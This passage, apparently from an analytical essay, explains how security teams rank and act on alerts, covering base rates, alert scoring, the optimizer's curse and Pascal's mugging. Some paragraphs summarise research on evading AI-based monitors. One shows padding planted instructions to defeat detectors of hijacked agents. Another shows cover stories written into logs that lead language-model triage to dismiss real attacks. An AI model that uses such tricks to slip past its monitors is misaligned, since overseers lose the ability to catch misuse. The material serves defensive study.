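4. Decide "attack" if the running ratio reaches the upper limit and "harmless" if it falls to the lower one. Otherwise, make another observation.

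Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, applied this to port scans, in which attackers try many network addresses to find vulnerable servers. Scanners guess at addresses, so more of their connections fail. Suppose a scanner's connection is four times as likely to fail as a harmless machine's, and a quarter as likely to succeed. For a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the limits on the likelihood ratio are 99 and 1/99. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64, and a fourth raises it to 256, which is above the upper limit. On traffic from two real sites, the method needed only four or five connection attempts to detect a scanner, far fewer than earlier methods.

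Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. The proof assumes two fully specified alternatives, such as a scanner and a harmless machine, each with a known failure rate. An attacker who behaves differently from the one assumed may take longer to detect or may escape detection altogether.

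These limits control the false-positive rate, which is not enough when attacks are rare. If one machine in 10,000 is a scanner, a ratio of 99 still gives a precision of only about 1%. An organisation should therefore calculate its upper limit from the base rate and the break-even precision of the step it is considering. For the database shutdown, the combined ratio has to reach about 2,100. Pattern A provides a factor of 800, leaving the factor of 2.6 calculated earlier.

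A sequential test also limits the risk of a false alert from repeated checks. If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate checks a harmless session 100 times, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alert. Wald showed that the running likelihood ratio for a harmless case has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many observations there are.

False alerts are a practical concern in long sessions with AI systems. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a detector that reads a language model's internal activity as it works. The detector flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens (short pieces of text). That rate is low for such long sessions, but it would still mean 5,600 false alerts per million harmless sessions.

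A simpler method is to count suspicious events. In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026), a language model judged each round of a team's work, and the system classed an agent as malicious only after several suspicious rounds. A threshold of three best balanced false accusations against missed attackers. But a count weighs weak and strong signals equally. It also never goes down, so a harmless agent that works for long enough will probably reach the threshold.

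### Adding up scores for one user or machine

Risk-based alerting applies the idea of accumulating evidence to security logs. A detection rule that finds something suspicious doesn't alert an analyst. It adds a score to the record of the user or machine involved, and an analyst receives an alert only when the record meets some further condition. In an example from Splunk's guide to the method, five events involve one machine:

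| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Traffic on an unusual port | 10 |
| Possible contact with an attacker's server | 25 |
| Alert from a noisy intrusion detector | 15 |
| New program set to run at startup | 30 |
| New scheduled task | 35 |
| Total | 115 |

None of these would justify an alert alone, but together they exceed a threshold of 100 points in 24 hours. Other conditions cover longer periods and are met when, for example, events come from three separate data sources within three days, or signs of several stages of an attack appear within seven days.

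Adding risk scores would measure the strength of the combined evidence if each score were the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and the signals were independent, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Splunk instead calculates its scores from impact and confidence, so adding them counts the same impact repeatedly. If five signals point to one $500,000 theft, the total counts that loss five times, as if $2.5 million were at stake.

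Repeated alerts can also inflate the total. If a faulty backup program triggers a 10-point rule eleven times in a day, it scores 110 and reaches an analyst, though the last ten alerts add almost no evidence. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such faults usually trigger one rule many times, whereas a multi-step attack is more likely to trigger different rules. In the paper's tests, counting different rules ranked alerts better than counting all alerts.

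How a system combines its signals can greatly affect how many attacks it finds and how many false alerts it raises. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated an organisation of 200 people with computer systems modelled on Google's published designs. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, a system that simply added the scores found 2% of attacks, while one that gave less weight to rules that fired often and used a formula that kept the total below 1 found 49%. Extending the time a score took to lose half its weight from one hour to 24 raised false alerts from about 10 a day to 120. The simulation contained about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real organisation of that size would face, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the percentages.

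### How long to wait

An attacker can do damage while a defender collects evidence. *Intrusion-detection policies for IT security breaches* (Ögüt, Çavuşoğlu and Raghunathan, 2008) examines how long an organisation should wait before acting on an intrusion signal. It assumes that hackers are a small share of users, so acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring all signals makes the detector useless.

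They calculated the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method that accounts for the decisions that follow each action. Because the result is hard to use in many organisations, they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy based on a shorter time horizon. In simulations, it behaved much like the best policy and outperformed several common ones, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals. A related paper, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), found that adjusting the detector's settings reduced costs significantly compared with changing only the waiting time.

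In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) studied a defender who can end any intrusion by blocking all outside access to a network, but doing so also stops the service for everyone else. The defender sees only the numbers of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, and has to infer from them whether an intrusion has begun. The best policy is to keep the service running until the evidence passes a threshold. They assumed a 20% chance that an intrusion begins at each time step, far higher than the base rates in the earlier examples. If attacks were rarer, the defender would need to see much more suspicious activity to reach the same probability of an intrusion.

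### A ladder of steps

Most organisations have options between waiting and shutting everything down. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) analyses a defender who can take a limited number of defensive actions. Under the best policy, the defender takes each action when the probability of an attack reaches a threshold, and each threshold is at least as high as the one before. The defender can therefore take the first action on fairly weak evidence but should save the last for a more probable attack.

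The same idea suggests handling Pattern A in graduated steps. The table applies the break-even formula from the previous section to invented costs and a possible loss of $500,000.

| Step | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | $0.01 | 100%, with later steps | 1 in 50 million |
| Run an automated check | $1 | 100%, with later steps | 1 in 500,000 |
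| Have an analyst review it | $100 | 100% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Suspend the account overnight | $1,000 | 50% | 1 in 250 |
| Shut down the database | $20,000 | 100% | 1 in 25 |
| Report the user to the police | $10,000 | 10% | 1 in 5 |

Logging and automated checks don't stop a theft, so their figures hold only if someone acts on what they reveal. Suspending the account prevents only half the loss because some thieves will have access to another account. The police report costs less than a shutdown but needs the strongest evidence, because most of the damage is done by the time the police act.

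A Pattern A alert, with a precision of about 1 in 60, justifies suspending the account but not shutting down the database. If the company cannot suspend a single account at night, it should consider adding that ability.

The break-even precision compares a step with doing nothing, which is the wrong comparison when a milder step is available. Replacing a suspension with a shutdown costs another $19,000 and prevents another $250,000 of loss, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of theft is above 7.6%, not 4%.

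The destination check raises the probability to 44%. At that level, the shutdown is clearly better than the suspension, and the probability is also above the break-even point for a police report. But the administrator is still probably innocent. A company that requires a higher probability before it exposes someone to a police search should wait for an analyst's findings. In the meantime, it can shut down the database, which protects the data without accusing anyone.

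### Attacks that leave little time or evidence

For Pattern A, checking first can be worthwhile even though an attack continues during the check. If half the data were gone by the time the destination check finished, checking and then shutting down would still gain about $2.5 million a month. It would stop being worthwhile only if less than 9% of the loss were still preventable.

Accumulating scores takes longer than checking one export. The method that worked best for Uetz and colleagues used alerts from before and after each event, so with a one-hour window it had to wait 30 minutes to score an alert. Splunk questions whether teams need to know about every detection within five minutes, since attackers typically remain in a network for months. That reasoning works for slow intrusions, but a bulk export can be over in minutes.

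A better answer is to limit the damage while gathering more evidence. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, have infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within minutes. Schechter, Jung and Berger therefore combined a sequential test with a limit on how fast a machine can make new connections in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (2004). The limit slows an infected machine until the test reaches a decision. The automatic delay on large exports suggested earlier would work the same way.

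Physical threats raise the same issue. In *Intruder detection*, Ben-Zvi and Nickerson asked how many signals a system should require before it alerts responders, using the example of sensors that monitor small boats near an anchored battleship. Waiting for another signal makes a false alarm less likely but gives a hostile boat time to come closer.

Acting automatically saves time but can reduce the number of attacks stopped. In Canale's simulation, a system that acted on a language model's verdicts contained attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when people reviewed every alert. The system also cut the number of alerts people had to review from 76 a day to six. But it contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 for the human reviewers, and two of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity.

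Another objection is that an attacker who acts only once may never cause a second alert. Splunk's rule for stolen Windows passwords has a score of 90, so one alert from it would not reach a threshold of 100. Splunk lets customers multiply the scores of privileged users, for example by 1.5, which would raise the total to 135, but that doesn't help if the attacker uses an ordinary account.

But the second piece of evidence doesn't have to be another alert. The destination check provides new information about the same export, so it works even if the thief does nothing else. A system can also send rare and severe signals directly to analysts, which raised the share of attacks found in Canale's simulation by up to 1.9 percentage points.

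Patient attackers can keep their scores from adding up by spacing out their steps until earlier scores expire. Uetz and colleagues reply that this is harder than it sounds, because a single step often triggers several rules. Attackers can also divide their work between accounts, since each account starts from zero if it is scored separately. *Magnet* (2026), which proposes a way to detect misuse of AI across sessions, describes reports of people using several accounts, sessions and models to improve harmful outputs step by step. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after her name became public.

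Linking related accounts and machines can help detect attacks that cross several systems. When Canale spread suspicion scores between linked users, devices and services, the share of these attacks detected rose from 62% to 81%, with the same limit on false alerts. But the method also raises the scores of harmless people who share a machine or service with a suspect.

### When cheap checks become expensive

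Running a $1 check on Pattern A's alerts costs the company about $1,000 a month, compared with $1 million for running it on every session. Canale's language model examined about 85 alerts a day at up to $0.009 each, for a daily total of less than $1. Examining all 422,509 daily events would have cost up to $3,800 a day. Cheap rules therefore have to select which events get a more expensive check, and that check can't find attacks the rules miss.

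A check takes effort, but wrongly dismissing an attack can be far more harmful. When Canale let language models close alerts, the models removed about 90% of the false ones, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. Attackers could make this worse by writing cover stories into the logs, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a program for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, such stories led the weaker of two models to dismiss 56% of the attacks it had not already dismissed.

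Canale's remedy was to send the highest-scoring alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was highly confident. Under these rules, the stronger model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict in three simulated periods, but it missed four of 23 in three new ones.

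## How well precision and impact can be estimated

A company can get reasonable figures for Pattern A's precision and impact from its own records. Sixteen of the pattern's 1,016 alerts were real, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 2.5% for its long-run precision. Multiplying by impact gives an expected loss of $4,500 to $12,500 per alert. Anywhere in that range, an analyst's review is worthwhile, a $20,000 shutdown is not, and Pattern A stays second in the three-pattern example, so the company doesn't need a better estimate.

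The difficult patterns are those that have never detected a real attack but would prevent an enormous loss if they did.

### No real attacks in 300 alerts

Suppose a new rule, Pattern D, flags unusual commands to the company's backup system. Such commands could be the start of an attack that destroys all the company's data and costs it $50 million. Analysts have reviewed 300 alerts from this rule, and every one was false.

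If all 300 alerts were false, the precision could still be anything from zero to about 1%, because even if one alert in 100 were real, there would be a 5% chance of 300 false alerts in a row. The expected loss per alert could therefore be anything from nothing to $500,000. As a rule of thumb, if all of n alerts were false, the upper limit on precision is about 3 divided by n.

| Alerts reviewed, all false | Upper limit on precision (95% confidence) | Upper limit on expected loss per alert |
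|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | $4.8 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | $500,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $50,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $5,000 |

A $100 review of a possible $50 million loss breaks even when one alert in 500,000 is real. To show from its own alerts that precision is below that level, the company would have to review 1.5 million alerts without finding an attack. At 300 alerts a month, that would take more than 400 years.

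The upper limit is a poor basis for ranking patterns, because it is highest for the patterns that nobody has tested. A rule that has raised three alerts, all false, has an upper limit of 63%. An expected loss should use an average over all the plausible values of precision, weighted by their probability. That average depends on what the company believed before the first alert. If it began by treating every precision from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after 300 false alerts it would estimate a precision of one in 302, for an expected loss of $166,000 per alert. If it began with the record of similar rules, say one real alert in 10,000, the same 300 alerts would lead it to estimate one in 10,300, for an expected loss of $4,900, lower by a factor of 34.

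Other companies' experience can be more informative than the company's own alerts. Suppose one similar company in 1,000 suffers such an attack each year, and Pattern D would detect 80% of these attacks. The company should then expect 0.0008 real alerts a year among 3,600, or about one in 4.5 million. The expected loss is $11 per alert, so a $100 review isn't worthwhile. If the attacks hit one company in 100 each year, the expected loss is $111 per alert and the review just pays for itself. As long as the other companies are similar, an outside figure that could be wrong by a factor of ten still narrows the range far more than the 300 alerts do.

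All these estimates assume that analysts recognise a real attack when they review one. They may not, as when FBI agents dismissed the warning about Tamerlan Tsarnaev. If analysts wrongly dismiss half of the real attacks they review, 300 alerts that all appear false are compatible with a precision of up to 2%.

### What laboratory tests leave uncertain

A company can also calculate precision from a detector's test results and an assumed base rate. In October 2026 Abbasi and colleagues examined how well this works for detectors of hijacked AI agents. These agents use tools such as email and web browsers, and attackers can hijack them by planting instructions in the text the agents read.

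Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that also contained harmless sessions, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples, and no evaluation varied that share. In their own tests, the detector mentioned earlier, with an AUROC of 0.879, had a precision of 0.076 at a 2% base rate. That precision depends on which harmless sessions the test contains, because the detector flagged "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks, more than three times as often as ordinary ones.

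| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

Precision varies by a factor of three across the rows, even though the detector, the threshold and the base rate are the same in each. Which row applies to a particular company depends on how often its own users do harmless things that look like attacks, so a larger test of the same kind would not settle it.

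A test with no false alerts can also leave precision very uncertain. Another detector in the study flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, so its measured precision was 100%. But its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, in which case its precision at a 2% base rate would be only 77.1%. At Pattern A's base rate of 20 attacks per million sessions, its precision could be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%. To show that a detector with an 80% detection rate has at least 50% precision at Pattern A's base rate, a company would have to test it on about 190,000 harmless sessions without a false alert.

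The results also did not carry over reliably from one benchmark to another. Detectors trained on one benchmark ranked sessions from a second no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. A released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request did better, with an AUROC of about 0.93 on the second benchmark, though it had not been trained on either. But when it used one particular language model, its precision at a 2% base rate was 0.320 on one benchmark and 0.054 on the other.

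One benchmark was synthetic and the other had only 392 harmless sessions, so none of these figures is a good estimate of precision in real use. They are better evidence of how much precision can change between settings. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts. A team that does this can estimate the false-positive rate for its own mix of harmless activity, but it still has to guess the base rate of attacks until it has found some.

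### Attackers who respond to the policy

Attackers can learn which alerts a company ignores, so ignoring an alert can make the attack it detects more common, whereas a disease doesn't become more common because doctors stop using a particular test for it.

Suppose Pattern E flags exports to personal email accounts. It raises 1,000 alerts a month, and on average one alert in 10,000 is a $500,000 theft. The expected loss is $50 per alert, half the cost of a review, so the company stops reviewing them. Thieves learn of this and begin to use this route for ten thefts a month. Now about 1% of the alerts are real, and the expected loss is about $5,000 per alert. The original estimate was correct, but it became wrong because the company stopped reviewing the alerts.

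Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too unlikely to succeed. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and neither of the top two happens. If another attacker always chooses the attack at the top of the list, any ranking will appear accurate, including a random one.

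Keeping the ranking secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example, a terrorist can attack one of two ports, and a successful attack would kill a million people. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. The defender can protect one port heavily, which would save 900,000 lives if an attack there succeeded, or protect both lightly, which would save 800,000 lives if an attack on either succeeded.

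Port B looks like the obvious target. If the terrorist can't learn much in advance, protecting B heavily saves an average of 540,000 lives, while protecting both ports saves 480,000. But suppose the terrorist can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the terrorist would then attack A instead. Protecting both ports is then the better choice, saving an average of 576,000 lives, because it also helps when the terrorist switches. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can discover, which the defender often doesn't know.

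*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises scores that multiply these three factors. Such scores treat risk as probability times impact, with the probability split into threat and vulnerability. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the paper proposes that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each of their options and choose accordingly.

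Game theorists have studied a version of this problem, the inspection game, since the 1960s, at first to work out how to check compliance with arms control treaties. An inspector cannot check everything, and the other side decides whether to cheat. The other side can safely cheat on any activity the inspector never checks, but always checking an activity wastes most of the effort, because less frequent checks would also deter cheating. The inspector does best by checking at random, just often enough to make cheating unattractive.

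For Pattern E, suppose an employee gains $20,000 from a theft that nobody notices and loses the equivalent of $480,000 if caught. Stealing is worthwhile only if the chance of a review is below 4%. If the company announces that it reviews a random 5% of these alerts, and employees believe it, the thefts should stop. These fifty reviews a month cost $5,000, while the ten thefts would have cost $5 million.

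The reviews will then find nothing, and a manager who judges them by their precision will want to end them, which would bring the thefts back. If the company can't commit to a fixed rate, the game predicts that thieves will steal just often enough for the reviews to break even. Pattern E's precision would settle at one in 5,000, and the reviews would seem barely worth their cost. In both cases, the precision doesn't measure how many thefts the reviews deter.

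Random reviews may not deter an outsider using a stolen password, who may lose only the password if an analyst notices. Without deterrence, a 5% review rate would catch only one theft in 20. But the company can still learn from random reviews that attackers have moved to lower-scoring patterns, which it would never discover by reviewing only the highest-scoring ones. If ten thefts a month were hidden among 1,010 alerts, 50 random reviews a month would have a better than three in four chance of finding at least one within three months.

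Attackers can also lower the detection rate. For the simpler detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested, one of the strongest clues was the length of the text that an agent's tools returned, and attackers write part of that text. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the detection rate fell from 77% to 3% for the detector with an AUROC of 0.879. They did not test whether the longer instructions would still have fooled the agents.

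### Impact on a rating scale

Many organisations estimate impact on a scale instead of in money. A severity of 100 or a label of "critical" is easy to assign, but these ratings usually aren't proportional to the losses they represent, so calculations that multiply them can be misleading.

Suppose the company in the three-pattern example rates the impact of Pattern A's data thefts at 100, Pattern B's payment frauds at 80 and Pattern C's laptop malware at 40. It then multiplies each rating by that pattern's precision, much as Splunk's formula multiplies impact by confidence.

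| Pattern | Precision | Impact rating | Rating × precision | Expected loss per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bulk exports | 1.6% | 100 | 1.6 | $7,900 |
| B: changed bank details | 40% | 80 | 32 | $20,000 |
| C: malware on laptops | 60% | 40 | 24 | $1,200 |

Pattern B appears 20 times as urgent as Pattern A, but its expected loss is only about 2.5 times as high. This is because a data theft costs ten times as much as a payment fraud but is rated only a quarter higher. The scale overstates Pattern C's urgency even more. Pattern C appears 15 times as urgent as Pattern A, although its expected loss is less than a sixth as large. On a 100-point scale proportional to cost, Pattern B would have an impact of 10 and Pattern C an impact of 0.4.

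A risk matrix is a table that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

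This is easy to reproduce with alerts. Suppose a matrix defines high precision as at least 50% and high impact as at least $500,000. An alert that is high on only one measure gets medium priority, and an alert that is high on neither gets low priority.

| Alert | Precision | Impact | Priority in the matrix | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
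| Rare and severe | 5% | $700,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| In between | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |

The alert with four times the expected loss of the others comes last, whereas a random order would put it first a third of the time.

JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, describes a review that looked for published studies showing that risk matrices improve decisions and found none. That doesn't prove that a matrix is worse than no method, and defenders say that matrices are simple and help people discuss risks. But a team would need a reason other than published studies to trust one.

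One repair is to make each step on the scale a fixed multiple of the one before. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that when the axes represent real quantities, neighbouring bands usually differ by a factor of ten. The team should then add the two band numbers, because they work like logarithms. Suppose impacts from $1,000 to $10,000 are in band 1, impacts up to $100,000 in band 2 and impacts up to $1 million in band 3. Precision from 0.1% to 1% is in band 2, up to 10% in band 3 and up to 100% in band 4. Patterns A and B both score 6, and Pattern C scores 5. These scores summarise the patterns fairly, although precision multiplied by impact could still differ almost a hundredfold between two alerts with the same score. If the team multiplied the band numbers instead, Pattern A would score 9 and Pattern B 8, which would rank them in the wrong order.

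*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ordinal scales with real quantities, expressed using ranges and probability distributions. Ranges matter because a typical loss can be far below the average loss. Suppose an expert thinks a data theft would typically cost $500,000, with a 5% chance of costing less than $50,000 and a 5% chance of costing more than $5 million. If the losses follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the average is about $1.3 million. Pattern A's expected loss per alert would then be about $21,000, slightly more than Pattern B's. Using only the typical cost would have wrongly ranked Pattern A below Pattern B.

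### The optimizer's curse

Even if a team's estimates are correct on average, its estimates for the top-ranked patterns will tend to be too high. A pattern can reach the top because its expected loss is large or because the team overestimated that loss, and selecting the highest estimates selects for both. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect *The Optimizer's Curse*.

In Smith and Winkler's example, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart. If they are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, it is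 0.07. These figures come from the 2007 correction, because the original paper understated the disappointment.

The optimizer's curse grows with the number of options. With 30 options of equal value, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). A company might have 50 rules for severe attacks, each with a true expected loss of $5,000 per alert, and its estimates might usually be within a factor of three of the truth. The highest estimate would typically be about $55,000. A $20,000 shutdown would then seem clearly worthwhile, even though the true expected loss justifies only a much cheaper step.

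The problem is worse when some estimates are more reliable than others. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains that a cut-off on raw scores lets through too many members of the group with noisier scores, and that they are worse than those it lets through from the other group. Suppose the company has 50 well-measured rules, with estimates usually within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, and 50 poorly measured ones, with estimates usually within a factor of ten. If all 100 have the same true expected loss, about 17 of the poorly measured rules will rank above the highest-ranked well-measured one. Rules for rare and severe attacks are usually the hardest to measure, which will often be part of the reason they fill the top of a list.

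Auctions have a similar effect, the winner's curse, because the highest bid often comes from the bidder who overestimated the most. *Decision System Engineering* cites the sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope in 1969. The winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million.

The same mistake is common in research. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two used an estimated model to calculate the benefit of a policy chosen from data, which tends to exaggerate that benefit. A security team does much the same if it chooses the ten patterns with the highest estimated expected loss and reports the sum of those estimates as the loss it has covered. It would get a fairer figure by counting the attacks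 that those patterns detect in the following months.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the team would have expected before seeing the data, and to move unreliable estimates furthest. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, does a simple version of this by adding ten imaginary reviews with the average score to every beer, so a beer with three perfect reviews stays close to the average. A security team could do the same for precision. If 2% of alerts across all its rules are real, it could add 50 imaginary alerts to each rule's record, counting one as real and 49 as false.

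| Rule | Real alerts | Measured precision | Adjusted precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule | 3 of 10 | 30% | 6.7% |
| Pattern A | 16 of 1,016 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Pattern D | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0.3% |

The adjustment greatly lowers the estimate for the new rule and hardly affects Pattern A. It raises the estimate for Pattern D from an implausible zero to 0.3%, which gives an expected loss of about $140,000 per alert. But the choice of 50 imaginary alerts doesn't come from the data. With five, Pattern D's expected loss would be $16,000, and with 500 it would be $625,000. The 2% average may also be too high for Pattern D, because rules for very rare attacks are probably right less often than rules for common malware.

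With enough data, a team can estimate the strength of the adjustment instead of choosing it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for product experiments at Meta, with a separate adjustment for each experiment. The method reduced bias more than existing ones, both in simulations and on real experiments. However, Meta has many experiments to learn from, and a security team may have only a handful of real attacks.

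How much a team needs to correct its estimates also depends on how it will use them. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that no single correction suits every purpose, and that uncorrected estimates can work well for choosing between options. If every estimate is equally reliable, correcting them all leaves their order unchanged. Correction matters more when the team compares an expected loss with the cost of a shutdown, or ranks a well-measured pattern against one that has never been right.

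### Pascal's mugging

A company can put a figure on some large losses, such as $50 million. Other warnings, like a tip that someone is preparing an engineered pandemic, concern losses with no obvious limit. Multiplying probability by impact can then make extreme steps seem justified on almost no evidence.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with an imaginary conversation. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to reward him the next day. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so the offer has an expected gain of nearly 100 days. He can't find a mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet. Bostrom credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

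The mugger wins because he chooses the size of the reward after hearing the probability. Threats can work the same way. Suppose an anonymous caller threatens to kill a million people, and the authorities value a life at $10 million. Closing an airport for a day at a cost of $10 million would be worthwhile if it had a one in a million chance of preventing the attack. If the caller says "a billion" instead, a one in a billion chance is enough. Changing one word lowers the required probability by a factor of a thousand, and nobody can tell whether the true chance is one in a million or one in a billion.

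The one percent doctrine differs from Pascal's mugging because 1% is a high probability for a catastrophe, and investigators can often find evidence for or against the threat. Pascal's mugging also doesn't require magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the distant future of humanity.

#### Limiting the impact

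One reply is that impact has a maximum, so beyond some point a larger catastrophe counts for hardly any more, and the mugger gains almost nothing by raising the offer. A maximum is reasonable for a company's own losses, since it can't lose more than it is worth, but it is much less convincing for deaths.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain the drawback of such a limit. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to swap that for 100 years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and hardly changes the probability, but after 50,000 trades the chance of receiving anything is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>.

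Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be "reckless", ranking any certain benefit below a tiny chance of a large enough one. It may be "timid", holding that at some point no increase in the reward can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Or it may hold that A is better than B and B is better than C, but that A is not better than C. A theory that ranks options by expected value and sets a maximum value is timid.

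If a government treats no attack as worse than one that kills 1,000 people, it would rank an alert with a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths above an alert with a 0.9% chance of a million deaths. Beckstead and Thomas especially doubt that there is a limit on how bad things can be, because additional years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they accumulate.

An attack can't kill more people than are alive, but that limit is too high to be useful. At $10 million a life, the death of everyone would be a loss of about $80,000 trillion. Spending $100 million to prevent it would be worthwhile even if its probability were only one in 800 million, and nobody can estimate a probability that small.

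#### Discounting extraordinary estimates

Another reply is that the expected gain was never as large as the mugger claimed. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, applied the remedy for the optimizer's curse to such claims in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The rougher an estimate is, the further we should move it towards what past experience suggests.

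In Karnofsky's example, past experience suggests that the value of an action follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X too. Bayes' theorem gives an average of the two figures, each weighted by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Past experience has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X², so

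adjusted value = (1 × 0 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

The adjusted value is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. A mugger who raises the offer therefore makes it less attractive. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of multiplying an impressive estimate by a cautious-looking figure such as 1%. A large enough claim still ranks first after a fixed discount, so the discount has to grow with the size of the claim.

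The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error's standard deviation stays at 1 instead, the adjusted value is half the claim, and a mugger can again get any result by making a larger claim. Proportional error seems a fair assumption for an anonymous caller who could name any number, but not for an analyst who has counted the records in a stolen database.

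The normal distribution matters even more because it makes extreme values almost impossible. A value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10<sup>22</sup> times less likely than one at the mean. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates, but objected that the right distribution for Pascal's mugger is neither normal nor log-normal. Disaster losses often have much heavier tails. If a tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely, probability multiplied by impact stays the same as the claimed loss grows. If it is a fifth as likely, the product doubles with each tenfold increase, so the mugger can again succeed by claiming a large enough loss.

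Replying to a critic below the post *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Karnofsky wrote that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies an option nor shows that it is a good one. He also doubts that people can usually write down the right distribution, and prefers to rely on informed intuition and let others challenge it. Relying on intuition is harder to defend in a security team than in a charity evaluator. An analyst's intuition about a vivid threat may neglect the base rate, and a colleague can't check it as easily as a formula.

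Karnofsky requires more evidence the more someone asks him to do, and this is one of his working rules that is still useful here. The authorities can trace the anonymous call or ask whether the caller knows anything that only a real attacker would know. Either check takes little effort and could change the probability a great deal. If the authorities treat a one in a billion chance of disaster as a reason to close the airport, they should also weigh an equally small chance that the closure would cause a disaster, for example by delaying a medical flight or drawing police away from a real attack.

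## How false alarms change the people who answer them

The calculations so far treat the harm from a false alert as fixed, such as the loss of an hour of an analyst's time. Axelsson guessed that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore alarms. If so, a pattern that produces many false alerts makes its reviewers more likely to miss real attacks flagged by every other pattern they review. Hiring more analysts keeps false alerts from displacing real ones, but it might not keep analysts from learning to ignore alerts.

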